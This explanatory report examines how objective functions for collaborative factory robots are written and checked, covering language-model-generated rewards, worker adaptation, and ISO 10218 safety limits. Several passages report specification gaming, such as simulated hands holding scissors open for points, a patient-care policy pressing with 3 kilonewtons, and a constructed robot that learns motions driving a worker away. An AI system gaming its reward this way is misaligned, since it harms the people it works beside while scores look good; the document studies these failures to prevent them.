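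The high scores for choosing a video may be more useful to a factory. Guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so more than 90% is a good result. Workers who would struggle to write a reward may still recognise the motion it produces, at least in simple scenes.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward as a short computer program. Eureka, a system by Ma and colleagues, established the method that many later systems extend. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison published in October, describes the cycle:

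1. The language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards.
2. The software trains a separate policy in simulation with each candidate.
3. It scores the trained policies, for example by how often they complete the task.
4. It keeps the best candidate and reports to the language model how each term of that reward developed during training.
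5. The language model revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

In one round of Eureka, the language model wrote eight rewards for a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The policy trained with the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the policy trained with the worst never succeeded. According to the comparison, rewards from such systems typically score far higher on benchmarks than rewards people write by hand. But the method is still trial and error, done by a language model instead of an engineer.

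Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted how often it goes wrong. They examined the rewards that Eureka and a newer system, URDP, generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands, and found two kinds of failure:

| Failure | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming: high reward, failed task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| No useful learning signal: reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |

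In a task with scissors, the language model included a reward for the scissors being open. The simulated hands held them slightly open and collected points for the rest of the episode, which is another form of the handover loop. In a task where two hands lift a pot, the language model rewarded the pot's upward speed, which fluctuated so much that the policy learned nothing.

A missing learning signal mainly wastes computing time, because nobody would install a robot that has learned nothing. Specification gaming is more dangerous because the reward looks good, which makes the fault easier to miss. The percentages cover all the rewards the systems generated. Both systems then select among these using a score for the task itself, so faulty rewards probably make up a smaller share of those they select. Yang and colleagues had an interest in the result because they were presenting a competing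 method. They used only DeepSeek-V3.2, and a stronger language model may make fewer such errors.

Their method gives the language model a list of the quantities that affected success in earlier tasks, so that it can leave out the others. They tested it with a physical robot that people steered by remote control through three tasks, with 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each. A good reward should score a successful attempt higher than a failed one. When successful and failed attempts were compared in pairs, rewards written with the new method scored the successful one higher in 96.5% of pairs on average. The figure was 53.9% for rewards that the language model wrote without this help or any feedback, and guessing would give 50%. The robot did not learn from any of these rewards, so the test shows only that the new ones could recognise success in these three tasks.

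### High scores and unwanted motion

The October comparison used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5, to write the rewards for six published methods and two new ones on 21 simulated tasks. Two of the researchers then watched videos of the resulting motions. They rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so in the way they would expect.

On simple tabletop tasks, the raters' completion ratings mostly agreed with the benchmark's score, with a correlation of 0.78. On tasks where a robot cares for a simulated patient, the correlation was 0.36. In one of these tasks, a high-scoring policy for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, which is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. A simulated humanoid also reached high scores for walking and crawling while flailing its limbs. All nine learned policies that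 earned over 75% of the available score for walking or crawling looked unnatural to the raters.

The benchmark's own reward for walking and crawling was also at fault, along with the language model. The researchers tested that reward by programming two absurd motions by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking on the spot, and both earned comparable scores. Some of the systems used this measure to choose between rewards, so even a perfect search would have selected bad motions.

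Further rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's either. The researchers measured the difference for four methods on ten tabletop tasks. Between the first round and the last, it shrank significantly in one of the 40 combinations and grew in ten. The robots' performance can therefore improve over the rounds without the written objective getting closer to the benchmark's.

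Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural, and they agreed less about this than about completion. But a force of 3 kilonewtons doesn't depend on the raters' judgment. Force is a difficulty for robots that work with people because it doesn't show up on video. A person who approves robot motions by watching them can miss it, and so can the image-judging AI models that some of the systems use in place of the benchmark's score. A factory that lets a language model write its handover reward would have to measure the force on the worker's hand and include it in the score.

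### Checking a reward against ranked motions

Training a policy to find out what a reward produces takes time, and the result depends on the algorithm. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks the reward directly. A person ranks some trajectories, the software ranks them by their total reward, and the coefficient measures how far the rankings agree:

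coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a worker ranks four trajectories from the handover, and the engineer calculates their totals under the two shaped rewards, with a discount factor of 1:

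| Trajectory | Worker's rank | 1 point per approach | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handover | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| One false start, then handover | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Arm stays away | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Endless approach and retreat | 4 | 100 | 0 |

The reward with a point per approach agrees with the worker on two of the six pairs and disagrees on four, so its coefficient is (2 − 4) ÷ 6 ≈ −0.33. The potential-based reward agrees on four pairs and ties the other two, so its coefficient is 4 ÷ √(6 × 4) ≈ 0.82. Before the robot has learned anything, the engineer can see that the first formula is badly wrong. The second formula produces ties because it still has no penalty for a false start or a pointless movement beside the worker.

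The 2025 study tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in the hungry creature's world. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose which of two rewards would train the better policy. They chose correctly 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the coefficient added, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. The ranking came from the task's official measure, so it had none of the mistakes or changes of mind that a worker's ranking might contain.

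Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. An expert had compared pairs of video clips, and all participants could see which clip in each pair their current weights favoured. Six of them also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Policies trained with these six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

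The difference is large but uncertain, because the groups were tiny and results varied widely within them. Participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. Because of these results, the researchers tried learning the reward from the expert's comparisons instead of having people tune it.

In a factory, the result would also depend on which motions the worker ranks. The 2025 study recommends a varied set, because trajectories from one part of the task can't reveal errors in another. If none of the ranked motions brings the arm near a lowered head, a formula that doesn't account for lowered heads can still score a perfect 1.

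## How workers change their behaviour in response to the robot

When a worker ranks recorded handovers, each recording shows how the arm and the worker moved together. If the engineer then changes the weights in the objective function, the arm moves differently, and so does the worker. If the score depends on the worker's actions, the engineer therefore cannot judge it from the robot's motion alone.

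If the objective function for the invented station adds a penalty of 1 for each second taken and 2 for each second near the busy worker, the detour's total penalty is 6. The direct path's total is 8 if the worker keeps reaching across the bench, but only 4 if the worker pulls back as the arm arrives.

### Robot and worker as two players

Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat working together as a two-player game with incomplete information. Each player follows a policy and receives a reward that depends on the state and on both players' actions. The robot can't control the person, so it estimates the person's policy from observation and chooses its own for the best expected result:

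robot's policy = the policy that maximises E[Σ R(state, robot's action, worker's action)]

The sum runs over the time steps of the task, and E is an average over the policies the worker might be following, weighted by their probability. At the bench, let p be the probability that the worker pulls back. The direct path then has an expected cost of 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p, which is lower than the detour's if p is above 0.5. An engineer can therefore change the robot's motion without changing any weights, by changing its estimate of how the worker will respond.

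Nikolaidis and colleagues list the obstacles to solving this problem:

- Unknown human reward: the robot may not know what the worker is trying to achieve.
- Bounded rationality: people have limited time and attention, so even a robot that knows what the worker wants may predict the wrong action.
- Intractable computation: even if the worker always acts rationally, searching exhaustively for the game's equilibria takes too much computing in most cases. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing alone.
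- Several equilibria: even if both players want the same thing, two tanks can go to the worker and the robot in two ways, and without a signal neither knows which way the other has in mind.

The worker's policy also shifts as the worker learns about the robot. In one model, the person remembers only the last few steps and has a certain probability of switching to the plan the robot seems to be following. This probability measures how adaptable the person is.

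In one experiment, people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles, one of which earned the robot a higher reward. A robot that always went for that bottle had the highest performance by definition, but people trusted it less. Another robot first tested whether the person would follow its lead, and gave way if they didn't. It outperformed a robot that always followed the person, and people trusted the two about equally. An objective function based only on performance would have selected the robot that ignored people.

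### A closeness penalty that drives the worker back

In a hypothetical example, a robot gets 10 points for placing a part, but loses 1 point for each second it takes and 2 points for each second it spends near the worker. It can make a narrow motion, which takes 5 seconds, or a sweeping one, which takes 3. The worker can keep working or step back until the arm has moved away.

| Robot's motion | Worker's response | Seconds near | Robot's score | Value to the worker |
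|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | keeps working | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Narrow | steps back | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Sweeping | keeps working | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Sweeping | steps back | 0 | 7 | 0 |

An engineer who tests the formula with a dummy at the bench will find nothing wrong, because the narrow motion scores 3 and the sweeping motion scores 1. But a real worker steps back from the sweeping motion, which raises its score to 7. The worker keeps working beside the narrow motion, so its score stays at 3. A robot that learns from experience will therefore choose the sweeping motion.

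A heavier penalty for closeness makes this worse. At 4 points per second, the narrow motion scores 1 and the sweeping motion still scores 7, because the worker has stepped back. Penalizing the robot for the worker's lost time helps. If the worker loses 3 seconds by stepping back, the narrow motion scores higher once this penalty exceeds 1.33 points per second.

The case depends on the robot being able to work faster while the worker stands idle. That is plausible when they have separate tasks, but less so in a joint task like Lasota and Shah's. The robot must also be able to learn or predict how the worker reacts, because a planner that predicts the worker will stay in place will choose the narrow motion.

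Observed cases of factory robots learning to make workers yield are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from mobile robots that learn to cross simulated crowds. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) gives its robot 10 points for reaching the goal and deducts 20 for a collision. The simulated people avoid one another but ignore the robot because, the paper explains, the robot might otherwise learn to earn a high reward by forcing everyone to yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) takes the same precaution. Both papers treat this behaviour as a risk, but neither measures how often a robot would learn it.

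In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) report that one of their own planners had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of real pedestrians. A reinforcement-learning method that had no collisions in its original study was also unsafe in 17% of runs. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference to simulated people who yield too easily. The recordings may make planners look less safe than they are, since a recorded pedestrian can't step aside for a robot that wasn't there.

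### The freezing robot problem

A robot that expects no cooperation from people faces what *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, its planner judges every forward path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a feasible path typically exists.

A robot's planner may predict where each person might go and keep the robot out of all those places. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that overcautious predictions, taken together, can block every path. Trautman and Krause found that this problem has little to do with how exactly the planner predicts each person's movements. Their planner needed a model of how people make room for one another and for the robot.

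The same thing can happen at a workbench. Suppose the gap between a worker's elbow and a fixture is 50 cm, and the robot's arm needs 60 cm. Even with a perfect prediction of where the elbow would be without the robot, a planner finds no way through. But a worker who sees the arm coming would lean 10 cm to the side.

Freezing isn't necessarily safe, either. Trautman and Patel recount a six-month cafeteria study in which a robot that modelled people as independent of itself halted frequently and did three times worse on safety. The problem is still open, and *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) tests new methods with up to 21 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre arena. A workstation rarely has more than two people, and an arm can often wait for one of them to finish, so the main harm from freezing there is probably lost time. Unlike a stop forced by a safety limit, freezing results from the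 planner's forecast, so a better forecast can prevent it.

A robot that predicts people will make room for it can also exploit that. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dragan describes cars that fail to merge because they predict traffic as if nobody would react to them. If such a car inches forward, other drivers may slow down and let it in. The robot in the constructed case uses the same knowledge of how people react to make the worker move away from the bench.

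*Navigating the Human Maze* (2024) tries to balance the two failures with a term in the reward:

penalty = sum over people of the distance between where each would end up with the robot's plan and without it

The robot may count on people to move, but its objective function penalises displacing them. In the constructed case, this penalty would make the sweeping motion less attractive if the worker were still standing back when the forecast ended. The paper compares only final positions, so that a plan is not penalised if it barely hinders people from reaching their goals. A worker who steps back and returns to the bench before the forecast ends therefore adds nothing to the penalty. To account for this delay at a workstation, the engineer would have to compare the worker's whole motion or the time the worker loses.

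### Planning for several possible objectives

A robot that doesn't know what the worker wants can plan for several possibilities at once. You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, start with a list of objectives the person might have. They then need to know how a person with each objective would behave, which depends on a robot policy that doesn't exist yet. To get round this, they temporarily assume that the person controls the robot too and sees everything it sees. The software solves this easier problem and turns the solution into probabilities:

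P(pair of actions) ∝ exp(Q ÷ T)

Q is the expected total reward after the person and the robot take that pair of actions. The modelled person makes only the best moves when T is near 0 and makes more mistakes as T increases. The software builds one such model for each objective, weights each model by the probability of its objective, and calculates the robot policy that does best on average across the weighted models.

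The test was a simulated repair job on a grid of 12 cells. To repair either of two broken devices, the person had to fetch a component and then work on the device at the same time as the robot. The robot also had to service a third device alone. It had no information about whether the person preferred to start with the left or right device. Ten people played eight rounds with each of three robot policies and had up to 30 steps to finish each round.

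| Person the robot planned for | Success with simulated people | Success with real players |
|---|---|---|
| Makes only the best moves (T = 0) | 14% | 16% |
| Somewhat erratic (T = 0.3) | 79% | 81% |
| More erratic (T = 0.5) | 87% | 75% |

The task and its rewards were the same in each row, so the large differences come from the robot's model of the person. Players often forgot to pick up a component and had to turn back. The first policy did not account for this and got stuck repeating itself, while the other two usually recovered. No player chose the first policy as the most comfortable to work with. The simulated people were as erratic as those in the third policy's model, which explains why that policy did best with them but not with real players.

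The method is far from ready for a workstation. The third policy took almost 1 hour 48 minutes to compute on a laptop, and the number of states grows with the square of the number of cells. The players moved a figure with a keyboard, so nobody shared space with a moving arm. The modelled people react to the robot within a round but don't learn from one round to the next, whereas half of the players said that they and the two better policies had adapted to each other. The robot can also prepare only for objectives on the list, so it is as unprepared for a worker who wants something else as it is for a scenario nobody thought of.

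### What workers do beside real robots

The most direct evidence from a factory comes from a small and fairly old study. Weiss and Huber (2016), in *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot*, interviewed five workers on a car assembly line after a three-week trial. At one station, the worker placed screws in a motor block and a robot tightened them. Four of the five said the robot determined their work and speed. One had to wait for it to finish its sequence. Another used to chat with colleagues between steps and no longer could, because the robot set the rhythm.

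This robot carried out predefined steps, so workers evidently rearrange their work around an arm even when it isn't optimising anything. Their complaints also show a weakness in using idle time to measure fluency, because it counts a pause the worker chooses the same as one the robot imposes. These imposed pauses can be long. In a laboratory assembly task that *Socially interactive industrial robots* describes, the robot needed about 50 seconds per cycle at the highest speed EU safety rules allowed, and the worker finished in about half that time.

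Speeding up the robot to shorten the wait can cause stress. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review, reports experiments in which people showed more signs of stress when the robot was closer or faster, and fewer when they could change its speed. In one study it covers, by Messeri and colleagues, stress was highest when the robot's pace served only to stimulate the person's productivity. This condition is the closest laboratory match to an objective function that rewards only throughput, although the finding is about stress, not about whether people kept away from the robot.

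People also change how they take objects from a robot. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, recorded how hard people pulled and which hands they used, and observed changes as the handovers continued. A release force tuned on the first day may therefore be wrong by the end of the week.

According to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who trust a system too little may stop using it, and people who trust it too much may rely on it when they shouldn't, which can lead to accidents. *Human-Cobot collaboration's impact on success, time completion, errors, workload, gestures and acceptability* (2024) says, citing earlier work, that operators who don't accept a cobot won't use it or won't use it well. These are general statements, and neither paper counts workarounds on a production line, such as doing the robot's step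 by hand to avoid waiting. Factory evidence on overtrust is equally scarce.

Some designs would make overtrust more dangerous. *Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings* proposes a robot that keeps a shorter safety distance from workers who trust it more, and that stops and returns to its starting position if they come closer than that. This suits a worker whose trust is justified, but months without an incident can make a worker careless, and the robot would then come closer to someone who is paying it less attention.

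### Where training and standard work are enough

A production engineer could reply that factory workers, unlike pedestrians, have training, fixed roles and standard work (a prescribed sequence of steps for each job), so their behaviour should be predictable enough to plan around.

There is good evidence from repetitive jobs that workers change their behaviour in response to the robot. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) notes that assembly is predictable and repetitive, and that people who repeat a task with a robot often fall into a regular pattern in space and time. Nikolaidis and colleagues found in pilot studies that people kept to a few dominant strategies even when very many sequences would have completed the task. They also had people and robots practise in a virtual environment and swap roles, so that the robot could learn both what the person does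 and what the person wants it to do. This improved measures of fluency and people's trust in the robot.

The reply is weaker when the people or the work vary, because the regular pattern applies only to short motions that people repeat precisely. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) notes that workers' speeds differ and change with experience and fatigue. A prescribed sequence doesn't prevent this. In *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task*, pairs of people developed habits of motion and force specific to their partner. They performed well at once when they met the same partner again but had to retrain with an unfamiliar one. If the same is true of robots, a substitute worker has to train with the robot from the beginning, and so does the regular worker after an engineer changes the objective function's weights.

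A robot that keeps adapting could undo some of the benefit of training workers. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* warns that unexplained changes in speed or path make a robot harder to anticipate, and recommends that adaptation stay within bounds, happen gradually where possible and be visible to the worker. A factory that relies on its workers' training has a good reason to keep the robot's policy fixed between planned updates.

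So the reply holds best at a station with short cycles, regular staff, separate roles and a robot that rarely changes. Even there, predictable behaviour may not be desirable. In the constructed case, a worker who has learned to step back in every cycle is perfectly predictable, and the robot gets the maximum score. The engineer would notice the problem only by filming the worker doing the same job with the arm running and with it parked, then comparing the recordings.

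## Safety limits set outside the objective function

A production manager could accept every difficulty described so far and still object that separate safety equipment can slow or stop the arm near people, whatever formula the planner follows. The equipment needs no information about what the worker wants or which weights the engineer chose, and an inspector can approve it without examining the planner. If it prevents injury, a bad objective function causes only delays and complaints, and the engineer can correct the function after the robot has started work.

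The objection is right about much of the danger, but how much depends on what the limits measure. The main rules are in ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). The 2025 edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification on working beside robots. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application, which includes the workpiece and the program, can be collaborative. The standard has two main methods for letting people near a moving arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard it can be.

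### Keeping a protective distance

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual form of separation monitoring. The robot runs at full speed while the worker is in an outer green zone, slows down when the worker enters a yellow zone, and stops when the worker enters a red one. The stopping distance has to be long enough even if the worker starts walking towards the arm at the worst moment:

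protective distance = worker's movement + robot's movement before braking + braking distance + intrusion allowance + measurement uncertainty

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines the intrusion allowance as the distance a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. If the system doesn't measure the worker's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s, a walking pace.

In an invented example, a robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds, so the worker can walk for 0.4 seconds before the arm stops. The intrusion allowance is 0.20 m and the measurement uncertainty is 0.10 m. The first row of the table gives the distance in metres for these settings, and each other row changes one setting.

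| Setting | Worker | Robot before braking | Braking | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Sensor 0.2 s slower | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| Robot at 2.0 m/s | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.22 |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Each extra tenth of a second of sensor delay adds 0.26 m to the required distance between the worker and the robot, because both keep moving during the delay. Doubling the robot's speed adds more than a metre, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the worker has longer to approach before the robot stops.

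Better equipment shortens the required separation distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of only 0.236 m for a UR10e, a modern cobot arm, moving at 5 m/s, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position. This looks too low because the calculation combines a stopping time of 0.1 seconds with a stopping distance of 5 cm, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm.

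In the coolant-tank handover, the direct route passed 0.2 m from the worker's head and the detour 0.6 m. With the invented settings, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s must stay at least 1.19 m away, so it could take neither route at that speed. It could take the detour if it slowed to about 0.23 m/s, but on the direct route it would have to stop. The limit therefore rules out the direct route whatever weight the engineer gave to clearance, as the production manager hoped. But a planner that gives clearance too little weight and doesn't account for the limit will still choose the direct route, and the arm will wait partway along it until the worker moves.

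Separation monitoring alone also cannot cover the handover. The protective distance at this station shrinks only to 0.46 m as the robot's speed approaches zero, and the arm has to move closer than that to place a tank in someone's hands.

### Capping the force of contact

Power and force limiting starts from how much force each part of the body can take. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the new edition of ISO 10218 keeps the limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. These limits are based partly on a University of Mainz study that measured where pain begins at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the limits as values at which nobody should expect an injury.

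To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for soft tissue with stiffness k. Compressing it until the force reaches F stores an energy of F² ÷ 2k. When a robot of mass m_R hits a body part of mass m_H at speed v, the energy that goes into compressing the tissue is ½μv², where μ combines the two masses:

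μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the force, stiffness and mass for each body region. ISO/TS 15066 counts a robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so a hypothetical arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying a 1 kg tank counts as 11 kg. The speeds below are for that arm.

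| Body region | Force limit | Highest speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 0.68 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 0.61 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.30 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 0.19 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.13 m/s |

These limits are for sustained contact. For most body regions, the specification allows at least twice the force if the contact lasts less than half a second, which also doubles the allowed speed. The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but the robot arm may hit the hand more than twice as fast as the chest, because the hand is lighter, so it recoils and absorbs less of the energy.

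A hand trapped against a fixture can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't change its mass model for this case, and they recommend treating the body part as infinitely heavy. This lowers the permitted speed for the hand from 0.68 to 0.15 m/s. To use the higher speed, an engineer has to be sure that the arm can't pin a hand anywhere along its path.

Tools and parts also matter, because a force does more damage when it acts on a smaller area. The specification also limits pressure, which makes the permitted speed proportional to the contact area. A bracket with a quarter of the contact area of a padded gripper can move at only a quarter of the speed. The rule for the robot's mass is another approximation. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule was often too cautious, but in some arm positions the robot's effective mass is larger than the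 rule assumes, so the calculated speed is too high.

Even the choice of limit can depend on interpretation. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper about the specification of that name, finds that the specification distinguishes sustained from short contact in two ways. One definition depends only on whether the body part can recoil, while the other also depends on how long the force lasts. If the arm briefly traps a hand and then lets go, one engineer may apply the limit for sustained contact and another the limit for short contact, which is twice as high.

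The numbers are still worth using, but these are reasons to check them. A cap on speed at a known station is far easier to verify than a set of weights in an objective function, because a technician can measure the force with an instrument.

### Limits on averages and limits on single motions

An engineer can also build limits into the planning software. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second total to the ordinary one and puts a bound on it:

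maximise E[Σ reward] subject to E[Σ cost] ≤ d

The engineer might set a limit, d, on the average number of seconds per cycle that the robot spends near the worker. This limit is easier to explain to a safety inspector than a weight in the objective function.

A limit can also select a compromise that a weighted sum cannot. In the earlier example with three routes past a worker, the middle route took 10 seconds, 2 of them near the worker, and no pair of weights selected it. Limiting every motion to 2 seconds near the worker rules out the close route, so the robot takes the middle route, which is faster than the wide one.

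Limiting the average time near the worker to 2 seconds gives a different result. A policy can toss a coin each cycle between the close route (6 seconds, 4 of them near the worker) and the wide route (12 seconds, none near the worker). It averages 9 seconds per cycle, 2 of them near the worker, so it meets the limit and beats the middle route. But no cycle goes the way people wanted, because the arm either spends 4 seconds near the worker or delivers the part after the 11-second deadline.

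Averages are even less suitable for limiting injuries. Suppose a fast motion hits the worker's hand with 400 N once in 100 cycles, and a slow motion brushes it with 12 N in every cycle. The averages are 4 N and 12 N per cycle, so a 10 N limit on the average would allow the fast motion and forbid the slow one.

The engineer can count how often the robot breaks a limit instead of adding up force, so that the bound applies to the probability of breaking the limit. Any bound above zero still allows the robot to break the limit sometimes. But if the bound is zero and the model assigns even a tiny probability to the worker lunging at a moving arm, the planner may find no acceptable policy except to keep the arm still.

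A related method ranks the goals instead of setting a bound. Wu, Hu and Lin (2017), in *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, divide assembly steps between a person and a robot. Their software maximises the probability of obeying rules such as "this must never happen", which are written in a formal language, and minimises the average cost per cycle. The highest achievable probability may still be below 1, and its accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it. Wu, Hu and Lin also assume that the software can observe the worker's trust and fatigue perfectly in real time, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

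### Filters that override single commands

A safety filter checks each command just before the arm carries it out. The planner pursues its objective function as usual, and the filter changes only the commands that would break the limit. One widely used kind relies on a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining margin:

h = lowest predicted distance to the worker − minimum permitted distance

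The filter accepts a command only if it meets this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

Here γ is a positive number that sets how fast the margin may shrink. With γ at 2 per second and a margin of 0.5 m, the margin may shrink by up to 1 m per second. At 0.1 m it may shrink by up to 0.2 m per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the planner's command fails the test, the filter looks for the passing command closest to it. If the margin starts positive, it never becomes negative, provided that a passing command always exists and the predictions are right.

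Parma, Tonola and colleagues built two filters of this kind for a UR10e robot arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026). The software predicts 500 times a second how close the worker would come to the arm while it braked, accounting for whether the worker is speeding up. They compared the filters with a standard module that only slows or stops the arm along its planned path. Each controller ran for 15,000 seconds in simulation with the same recording of a person's movements.

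| Controller | Laps completed | Path points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 41 | 100% |
| Filter free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% |
| Filter that can slow down and must stay near the path | 789 | 92.91% |

The filter that was free to leave the path completed the most laps by swerving, but some swerves took the arm into the operator's workspace. The arm kept its distance as required, but in a way nobody wanted, which can also happen when a robot's objective is misspecified. The third controller avoids most of this behavior by adding a limit on how far the arm may stray from the path.

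That controller also has its own objective function. Among the commands that pass the safety test, it picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of four terms: distance from the planned position, difference from the planned speed, size of the acceleration, and loss of pace. The weights come from an automated search and then stay fixed. Parma and colleagues list the fixed weights as a limitation because the weights trade path accuracy against quick safety responses.

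They conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but their test with a real robot shows that the guarantee depends on its assumptions. At some moments the arm was still moving towards the person although the distance was below the minimum, because the person had approached too fast for the motors to reverse the arm in time. The arm was braking or had been commanded to move away. A larger minimum distance would help, but it would also make the robot slow down more often.

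### What cautious limits cost in production

The 41 laps in that simulation are an extreme result. The standard module ran the arm at 15% of its planned pace on average, compared with 81% for the filter that stayed near the path. The pace differs about fivefold but the number of laps differs nineteenfold, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The lap count also depends on how often the recorded person came near the robot.

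Evidence from working factories points to a smaller loss. For *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used cameras to record where people stood in two production cells over several shifts. Workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the safety zone. The team's software calculated that the protective distance in one cell could be cut from 1.744 m to 1.435 m and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test. The researchers call their values indicative because they studied only two cells.

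A smaller zone isn't always more productive. A large one lets the robot run fast, but people who are only walking past keep stopping it. A small one causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. The software therefore looks for the zone that loses the least time:

loss = cost of a stop × stops + cost of slow running × share of speed lost

This is also a written objective, but it is unusually easy to write because the engineer can express both penalties as lost cycle time. It has no term for how workers feel about a robot that now runs 30 cm closer to them.

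Laboratory tests of more flexible limits have shown larger gains. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and colleagues that continuously recalculates the safety zone. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone and by up to 26.5% compared with another adjustable zone. Such tests typically assume that the robot knows exactly where the person is, which a factory sensor can't guarantee.

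In a German survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of companies that install robots said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. This is the opinion of people who sell faster robots, not a measurement, but it agrees with the direction of the other results.

A cautious limit can also be hard to relax. Bajrami and colleagues found only two companies willing to join the test. Both were reluctant to change a safety setup that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. If the production manager starts with safe limits and plans to improve the robot later, the factory may therefore keep the first version for years.

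### What the robot can still do within its limits

The two methods set limits on distance, speed, force and pressure, and allow any behaviour within them. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could satisfy the standards if it were kept switched off. An arm that stops whenever the worker is near also obeys every limit, but it never delivers a tank. In the laboratory task with a 50-second robot cycle, the limits caused much of the worker's waiting.

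The limits also don't cover the worker's posture or surprise. An arm can hand over every tank slowly and gently but at shoulder height, which eventually hurts the worker's back. It can also move fast towards the worker from behind, as long as it can stop in time. Separation monitoring strengthens one of the incentives in the example of the worker who steps back from a sweeping arm. The robot may move faster when the worker is farther away, so a robot that learns from experience has an added incentive to use the motion that drives the worker away.

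Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, anything the formula omits ends up at its lowest possible value. A safety limit helps by raising that lowest value, but the formula still doesn't reward the robot for staying above it. If the formula rewards only speed, the arm will tend to move as fast and come as close to people as the limits permit in every cycle.

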